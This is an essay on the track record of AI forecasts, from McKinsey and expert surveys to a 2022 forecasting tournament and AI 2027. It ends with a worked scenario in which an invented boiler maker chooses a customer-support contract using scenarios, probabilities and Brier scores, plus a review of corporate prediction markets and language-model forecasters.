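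McKinsey's new dates for creativity and reasoning were hardly forecasts, since they fell in the year it published them. Its overall forecast changed less. It now expected companies to be able to automate half of today's work activities between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045, about ten years earlier than before. This forecast sensibly accounts for costs and the speed of adoption as well as what AI can do, but a thirty-year range is little help to a company deciding when to act.

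Gartner listed generative AI among its emerging technologies in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, but the same chart had about thirty entries, including health passports and social-distancing technologies. In October 2021, Gartner predicted that generative AI would produce 10% of all data by 2025. The prediction has a date and a number, as a good forecast should, but nobody seems to know how to measure that share.

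Job advertisements were another early sign. McKinsey counted vacancies linked to fifteen technology trends and found that those for generative AI grew fastest between 2021 and 2022, by 44%. Vacancies for Web3, a set of internet services built on cryptocurrency technology, grew second fastest, by 40%. A scanner who ranked the trends by growth in vacancies would have put both at the top, though most companies could safely have ignored Web3.

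### What companies wrote and did

Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, added AI to the risks listed in their annual reports in 2018 and 2019. They mainly warned that their own AI products might be biased or cause harm, which would damage their reputations. That is a different risk from a rival's chatbot answering questions that people used to type into Google.

Google's position resembled Kodak's. Its researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017, and it had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT existed. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that ChatGPT had led Google's managers to declare a "code red". Google released its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, and by late 2026 its Gemini models were among the strongest. Unlike Kodak, Google could apply its existing skills and data centres to the new product, and its old business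 made money while it caught up.

Smaller companies had less room for error. Chegg, an American company that sold homework help, had more reason than most businesses to watch for software that could write essays. In May 2023 it told investors that ChatGPT was slowing its growth, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day.

Shell first put AI at the centre of its scenarios in February 2025, in a set on energy and AI. In "Surge", AI speeds up economic growth and, with it, growth in energy demand. In "Archipelagos", countries put their own security first. The third scenario, "Horizon", works backwards from net-zero emissions in 2050. The previous set, from March 2023, was mainly about energy security after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

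AI's importance was already obvious by 2025, so including it in the scenarios took no foresight. The scenarios will have to be judged on how well they describe AI's effects on growth and electricity demand, which will take years.

### Forecasts that were too fast

The forecasts so far mostly underestimated how fast the technology would progress, but companies often overestimated how quickly they would adopt it. The World Economic Forum surveys large employers for its *Future of Jobs* reports. In 2018, these employers estimated that machines accounted for 29% of the hours worked in their companies and expected 52% by 2025. In 2020, they put the share at 33% and lowered their 2025 forecast to 47%. In 2023, they put it at only 34% and expected 42% by 2027.

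These employers were predicting their own behaviour, which ought to be easier than predicting research. In 2018 they expected machines to take over another 23 percentage points of the work in seven years, and in the first five years the share rose by about 5. (The samples differed from survey to survey, so the comparison is rough.)

The same gap appeared with generative AI. In a McKinsey survey of sales and marketing executives, about 90% thought their organisations should be using it often, but about 60% said theirs used it rarely or never.

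Driverless cars are the best-known example of excessive optimism. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would mass-produce a car with no steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing services in 2021. It invested heavily in Argo AI, which was developing the software, but closed the venture in October 2022 and wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's managers were right that driverless ride-hailing was coming. In November 2026, according to *Fortune*, Waymo, another Alphabet company, was providing more than half a million driverless rides a week. Like Knight-Ridder with its tablet newspaper, Ford lost money by investing too early in a product that later attracted customers for another company.

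The driverless-car company Argo AI closed a month before ChatGPT came out. A manager who had learned from driverless cars to distrust predictions about AI would have had good evidence for doing so, but that distrust would have misled them about what came next.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has several times surveyed AI researchers, who might be expected to know better than employers. It asked those who publish at leading conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016, their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the summer of 2022 and to 2047 in late 2023.

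The researchers brought their forecast date forward by one year over six years, then by thirteen years in a little over one year. The main development in that second period was the release of ChatGPT and its successors. Revising a forecast after a surprise is rational, but a company that waited for this revision would have had no more warning than anyone who followed the news.

The researchers did better on specific tasks. In 2016 they expected AI to translate languages as well as a human amateur by 2024, write a good high-school essay by 2026 and drive a truck by 2027. Chatbots were writing decent school essays by the end of 2022, so that forecast was about four years too late on a ten-year horizon. McKinsey's 2017 date for understanding language was much further off. The researchers' 2049 date for a machine writing a bestselling novel also looks rather cautious now, though nobody has clearly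 proved it wrong.

### The 2022 tournament

The most thoroughly scored forecasts come from a tournament that ended weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate forecasts. It rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

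Four of the outcomes concerned what AI could do. MATH is a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and QuALITY asks questions about long passages of text. The table gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

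| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. If each of the four outcomes counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' is about 0.58, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

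The four outcomes make the forecasters look worse than they were. All four happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so they are closer to one surprise than four. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

The forecasters who greatly underestimated AI progress were, at the same time, far too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by then, and the median expert expected 600,000. The actual figure was about 10,000. A general rule such as "expect more change" would therefore have improved their AI forecasts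 but made their climate forecasts worse.

Experts beat superforecasters on all four AI outcomes. This fits the earlier evidence that good predictors know their field deeply, but it could also be simply because the experts expected more progress in AI and that progress happened to occur. The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about hydrogen and carbon removal, where optimism made their forecasts worse.

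### From the olympiad to research mathematics

After the olympiad, AI began solving problems that no human had solved. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published a computer-checked version of the proof. The next month, the Riemann hypothesis was proved, also with AI. It concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

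The Riemann hypothesis is also one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and an American foundation offers $1 million for solving each. The Forecasting Research Institute started a newer panel of AI experts in 2025 and asked them early on about these problems. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

The experts were right to think the event more likely than not. But a 60% chance spread evenly over fifteen years is about 4% a year, and the event happened in roughly the first year. The experts already knew about the olympiad result and three years of chatbots, so ignorance of recent progress does not explain why they expected it to take longer. Shale gas forecasts also stayed too low even after everyone knew about the boom.

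### Forecasting one year ahead

Forecasts for 2025 were better. Around the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 people did. As a group they expected fast progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median answers with the results.

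| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
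| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting scores for coding and mathematics are those of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open, so some people answered before they knew about it. The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were still almost exact, two of the others were within 13 percentage points, and only the forecast for Cybench was far off.

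The respondents were less accurate about AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected revenue to more than triple, but their estimate was only about half the true figure. They also overestimated how much the public would worry.

Survey respondents did about as well as chance at predicting how dangerous OpenAI would judge its own models to be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of about 0.26, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time. With only three questions, this could easily be bad luck. The ratings also depended on decisions by OpenAI, which removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its rules that April.

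### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, one of the groups that worked on Epoch AI's comparison, had published its own scenario in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes, almost month by month, how AI systems take over AI research and surpass humans at nearly everything by the end of 2027. It includes many dates and numbers that people can check.

AI 2027 predicted somewhat faster progress in 2025 than occurred. It expected AI agents to score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. It also expected 65% on OSWorld by mid-year, which AI reached a few months later. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones was about 65% as fast as forecast, and that most of its descriptions of events were on track.

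People tend to grade their own forecasts leniently, especially descriptive ones, but 65% is not a flattering grade. If progress had continued at 65% of the forecast pace, the events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive around the middle of 2029. That delay would hardly matter to a company that needs four years to rebuild its business. The grade covers only 2025, before AI's biggest results in mathematics.

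Compared with the other forecasts, *AI 2027* made a small error in an unusual direction. Critics can fairly reply that the early part of the scenario was easy to predict, since it mostly extended existing trends by a few months. Its alarming claims, about AI speeding up AI research and humans losing control, come later, and a good score on coding tests in 2025 is weak evidence for them.

### Did extending trends work better?

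The institute compared forecasts from the 2022 tournament with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the recent trend. The individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the extended trend.

But this result covers all 38 questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Both rules are almost bound to do well on such questions. A rule that assumes no change would have done very badly on the four AI outcomes, and the institute's summary does not report how the trend rule did on AI alone.

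Forecasts of AI test scores give more direct evidence. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on the MATH benchmark a year later. The forecasters expected about 13%, and it was about 50%. The test was only a few months old, so they had almost no trend to extend. By the end of 2024, forecasters had much more data on how quickly models improve at such tests, and they did far better. Their worst forecast was for Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Epoch AI found that many of those who explained their answers had argued that the test was hard instead of extending the trend. Some also assumed that companies would not publish high hacking scores.

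Extrapolating trends requires some care even with test scores. A score can't exceed 100%, and gains usually slow near the top, which may be why the forecast for SWE-bench was too high. A few people predicted RE-Bench scores above the highest its designers thought possible.

Extending the past trend would have underestimated revenue. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year. They also started from an outdated figure, since OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. But even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

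To be useful, a trend must also measure something that matters to the company. In 2019 nobody published a yearly score for how well a machine could do a secretary's job. Figures did exist for computing power and for how accurately programs predicted the next word in a text, and both were improving steadily. To forecast ChatGPT from those figures, a forecaster would have had to guess which abilities would appear as the numbers improved, and that a hundred million people would want to use them within two months of its release.

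Longer-range forecasts still differ enormously depending on whether people extend trends or rely on judgement. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a model by Epoch AI that extends past trends and gives a median date of 2036 for AI that transforms the economy. Epoch AI's staff do not treat this as their considered view. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute also found no clear link between accuracy on the first 38 questions and beliefs about the long-term risks, so the scores so far are little evidence of who is right. The next large batch of questions will be resolved in 2030.

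## How should an organisation forecast AI, given this record?

Forecasters predicted AI's progress in 2025 fairly well a year ahead, but most of their longer-range forecasts were wrong by years. An organisation therefore needs a way to plan for AI that still works when its forecast is poor. The six steps below are one attempt at this, though the evidence for them is uneven.

1. Name a decision that depends on AI, the date by which someone must make it, and how long it will bind the organisation. There is decent evidence that managers ignore forecasts with no decision attached. Companies closed scanning units that had no link to planning, and fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study in which American policymakers essentially ignored the results of two government forecasting projects. It is less clear that naming a decision solves the problem.
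2. Write a few scenarios that differ in how fast AI itself improves. The support for this comes from case histories, above all shale, where each pair of scenarios shared the assumption that failed.
3. Turn the scenarios into questions with a date and a checkable answer, and give each a probability. This step has the best evidence. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, used 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events and found that rounding the numbers into vague categories, like those behind words such as "likely", made them less accurate.
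4. Choose a few signposts. The evidence is mostly anecdotal.
5. Write down what the organisation will do if each signpost appears, and who will do it. This is little more than common sense, and it would probably not have saved Kodak.
6. Every quarter, score the questions that have fallen due and revise the rest. Practice does seem to help. As Cowgill and Zitzewitz found in *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2013), biases in employees' forecasts at Google and in Ford's sales forecasts faded over time. Nothing in the evidence favours a quarter over a month, but most large companies already review their budgets quarterly.

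### A contract for customer support

Calder Heating, the invented boiler maker, pays an outside firm to answer its customers' calls and messages. The firm offers either a five-year contract at £2.0 million a year, with no early exit, or one-year contracts at £2.2 million each. Calder's managers think AI might soon do most of this work. If AI can do so by the end of the second year and Calder is free to switch, the company will pay £0.2 million to install a system and then £0.8 million a year to run it with a small team of people, who would still take calls about gas leaks.

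For simplicity, suppose that prices stay the same, and that if AI is not ready by then, Calder uses the outside firm for all five years. The total costs are:

| Contract | AI ready within two years | AI not ready |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | £10.0 million | £10.0 million |
| One year at a time | £7.0 million | £11.0 million |

The one-year contract saves £3.0 million if AI is ready and wastes £1.0 million if it isn't. It breaks even when the probability that AI is ready is 25%, because 3.0 × 0.25 = 1.0 × 0.75.

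"Ready" has to mean something that two people who disagree could both check. Calder's team decides that the system must resolve 60% of a month's contacts without a person, and that no more customers than now may have to get in touch again within a week. Then it estimates the probability from three scenarios:

| Scenario | Chance of the scenario | Chance AI is ready in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
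| AI progress slows sharply | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| It continues at the recent pace | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| It speeds up | 25% | 70% | 17.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 40% |

The scenarios' probabilities must add up to 100%, which guards against the inflated totals that Tetlock found. Even in the fastest scenario, the team gives AI only a 70% chance of being ready, because employers have tended to adopt automation more slowly than they expected. All these numbers are judgements, and another team might reasonably arrive at 25% or 60%.

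At 40%, the one-year contract has an expected cost of £9.4 million, against £10.0 million for the five-year one. Calder signs for one year.

The signpost is a trial before the first renewal, in which an AI system handles a small random share of real contacts. The system passes if it resolves at least half of them. The team thinks it has an 80% chance of passing if AI will be ready in time, and a 20% chance if it won't. Among 100 companies in Calder's position, AI would be ready in time at 40, and 32 of those would see a pass. Of the other 60, 12 would also see a pass. So after a pass, the probability that AI will be ready in time is 32 out of 44, or about 73%. After a failure, it is 8 out of 56, or about 14%.

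Calder's managers write the trigger down before the trial starts. If the system passes, the head of customer service renews for one more year and begins preparing to switch. If it fails, Calder signs for the remaining four years at £2.0 million, provided the firm still offers that price. Signing makes sense then because the probability of 14% is below the break-even probability, which has dropped to 20% with one year gone. This plan lowers the expected cost from £9.40 million to about £9.27 million, so the trial is worth running if it costs less than about £130,000.

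Suppose the trial succeeds and AI is ready in the twentieth month. The team's original estimate gets a Brier score of (0.40 − 1)² = 0.36, and the revised one gets (0.73 − 1)² = 0.07. If AI had not been ready, the scores would have been 0.16 and 0.53. One outcome is too little to judge the team's forecasting by, so the team also needs a few dozen questions that resolve sooner.

### When a poor forecast is good enough

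To choose a contract, Calder's managers only need to know whether the probability is above or below 25%. Suppose the best possible estimate is 30%. A forecaster who says 90% recommends the right contract, despite an expected Brier score of 0.57. One who says 20% has a much better expected score of 0.22 but recommends the wrong contract, which costs Calder £0.2 million on average.

How much accuracy Calder needs depends on the price of flexibility:

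| Extra yearly price of the one-year contract | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 30% | 58% |

If flexibility costs 5% extra, Calder should buy it even if its managers think the chance that AI will be ready is only one in six. If it costs 20% extra, the estimate of 40% is just below the break-even point, and a better forecast becomes worth paying for.

The example somewhat understates the value of flexibility, because AI might be ready in the third or fourth year. It also leaves out the risk that the outside firm raises its price at renewal. Negotiating may help more than forecasting. With the right to leave the five-year contract after two years for a £0.4 million fee, Calder would pay the same as under the one-year version if AI is ready and £1.0 million less if it isn't.

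Some commitments, such as selling a factory, can't be made one year at a time. The forecast matters more for these, and it also has to reach further ahead, where the record is worst.

### Joining scenarios with scored questions

The second, third and fourth steps resemble a proposal in Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), which argued for reconciling scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Scenarios supply a range of futures that a forecaster extending the past might never consider. Forecasts of early events on the way to each future then show which one is becoming more likely.

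Scenario planners and probabilistic forecasters disagree about whether it makes sense to give scenarios probabilities. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) explained in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* that scenario planners think there are too many possible futures to give any of them a probability. Calder avoids most of this dispute because its three scenarios are bands on a single scale, the speed of progress, and together cover the whole scale. Richer scenarios could overlap or leave gaps, so their probabilities might not add up to 100%.

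Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a joint project of RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, sets out a method that combines scenarios with forecasting questions. Planners break each scenario into drivers and signals, write questions about the signals, and keep the questions whose answers are most likely to change a decision. When a question resolves in a surprising way, they revise the scenarios. The paper describes the method as exploratory, and its summary gives no results from using it. The case for the method therefore rests on evidence for its separate parts, and the evidence on scenarios is mixed. A fair test would give the same decision to teams with scenarios, teams with scored questions and teams with both, and compare their choices.

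### Prediction markets inside companies

Some companies have gathered forecasts from their staff through internal prediction markets. Employees use money, usually play money, to trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price serves as the probability, so a contract that pays $1 and trades at 40 cents implies a 40% chance.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied three of the largest corporate prediction markets. Google let every employee trade, mostly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Ford invited staff with relevant expertise to forecast weekly car sales and the appeal of new features. The third firm, anonymous in the published study but named as Koch Industries in the 2013 draft, had 57 hand-picked people forecast economic figures, commodity prices and political events.

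The markets were more accurate than the experts at all three companies, with squared errors about a quarter lower at Ford and Google and 8% to 9% lower at Koch. The Ford result is the most impressive because the company took its official sales forecast very seriously, but with only 78 forecasts it could be chance (p = 0.104). At Google and Koch, the "expert forecast" was just the set of ranges a knowledgeable colleague picked when setting up the market, perhaps without much effort.

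None of this shows that markets can foresee a discontinuity. Ford's experts, for example, issued their forecasts only eleven days before the sales week began. The study is more useful for deciding who should forecast. Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time, and people working on a project were more likely than others to bet on its success. At Calder, people outside the team installing the AI system should therefore also estimate when it will be ready.

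The markets could change decisions. Google had failed for six quarters to fill a senior executive job on a new project, and its traders had bet heavily against success. A senior executive acknowledged this at a company meeting and said that managers had adjusted their plans for the new team. Google filled the job the next quarter.

Yet most companies abandoned their prediction markets. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a review for the lending company Upstart, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland (2021) found that Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended with the academic collaboration behind it, and that Google's ended after its main advocates left. Good questions are hard to write, and an improvement of, say, 20% in a company's decisions may be too small for anyone to notice. The reviewers were much more confident that companies drop these markets than about why, and they advised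 against most internal ones.

Some of the most valuable questions are too sensitive for an internal prediction market. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said that the company most wanted probabilities on matters so sensitive that anyone who saw the price might become an insider under securities law. Google's second market, started in 2020, drew more than 175,000 predictions from over 10,000 employees in about a year, but the employees who spoke to Astral Codex Ten for *Mantic Monday* saw no sign that executives gave it much attention.

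Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a prediction market after it forecast trouble with a project, and one of those projects became a famous failure. The managers may have had respectable reasons, such as not wanting to demoralise staff over a problem they already knew about, but their actions still look a lot like Ansoff's power filter.

A company of Calder's size probably doesn't need a market. A dozen people can write their probabilities in a spreadsheet before discussing them, and somebody can average the answers and score them later.

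### Language models as forecasters

Software can now fill in some of that spreadsheet. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes AI forecasters, which are usually ordinary frontier models inside a program that leads them through a long research process. Many of these systems also combine several forecasts into one.

Language models have quickly become better at forecasting. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still ahead on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable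 from the superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this. The company sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. The superforecasters last took part in 2024 and mostly worked alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. The institute acknowledges that the comparison gets less reliable with age.

Questions from prediction markets pose a further problem, because the AI systems can see the market's price. Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that, as of August, no forecaster on ForecastBench, human or machine, had reliably beaten the price it was given. A system that copied the price would therefore have looked like an excellent forecaster.

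A live contest between people and machines does not depend on the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's latest contest, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. That is practically a tie, down from a gap of 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, though individual people still took the top four places. The sceptics are probably right that parity had not been proved in July, but by December the human lead was too small to matter to most planning teams.

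Price matters more to them. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research, cites a survey of competitors in an autumn 2025 tournament, in which the makers of the top 15 systems reported spending about $1.40 per question. At that rate, Calder could get forecasts on 60 questions every week for less than $100. The review also cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023-era model, made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. So there is a good case for using these systems to find base rates, draft questions and provide a second opinion on events outside the company.

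AI systems are weaker on two kinds of question that Calder needs answered. One is conditional questions, such as how likely the trial is to succeed if AI progress slows. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander (2026) for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters a year later.

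The other is AI progress itself, which Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Because AI forecasters share this bias with human ones, they are less useful as a second opinion. Calder's team should treat a machine's forecast of AI as one more estimate that may well understate the pace of progress, and should keep the scenario in which progress speeds up, however unlikely the machine rates it.

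### Speed, measurement and precedent

AI may change too fast for a quarterly review cycle. Even AI researchers revised their long-range forecasts sharply in the year after ChatGPT's release, and a planning team that met quarterly would have been out of date for much of that year. A company can partly address this by starting a review as soon as a signpost appears and leaving only the scoring for the end of the quarter. AI-generated forecasts make frequent updates easy, but Calder still needs months to install a system and retrain people, however often it updates its forecasts. If AI changes much faster than a company can, shorter commitments will help the company more than faster forecasting.

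Scored questions also favour whatever is easy to measure. Calder can count the contacts that a machine resolves more easily than it can measure whether a family whose boiler failed in January will buy another from a company that made them talk to software. Once managers' reputations depend on a number, they may improve the number instead of the service, for example by counting a customer who gave up as a resolved contact. The rule about repeat contacts helps a little. Having someone outside the project read a random sample of conversations would help more, as would letting the team record worries that it can't turn into scored questions.

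The hardest objection to relying on these precedents is that they may be a poor guide to how fast AI will change the economy. AI already does a growing share of AI research, whereas cameras played no part in designing better cameras. It also affects nearly every kind of office work at once, while film and shale gas each disrupted one part of the economy. A company that relies on the usual lesson of past cases, that adoption takes longer than enthusiasts expect, could therefore be wrong about AI.

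This is a good reason to distrust any single forecast, including a confident one that AI will transform everything by a particular year. It matters less for the contract calculation, because history affects only the 40% estimate. The 25% comes from the prices of the two contracts and the cost of running the AI system. If managers distrust the 40% estimate, they can try 20% and 80% to see whether the choice changes. It changes at 20%, but the one-year contract then costs only £0.2 million more on average. At 80%, it saves an average of £2.2 million.
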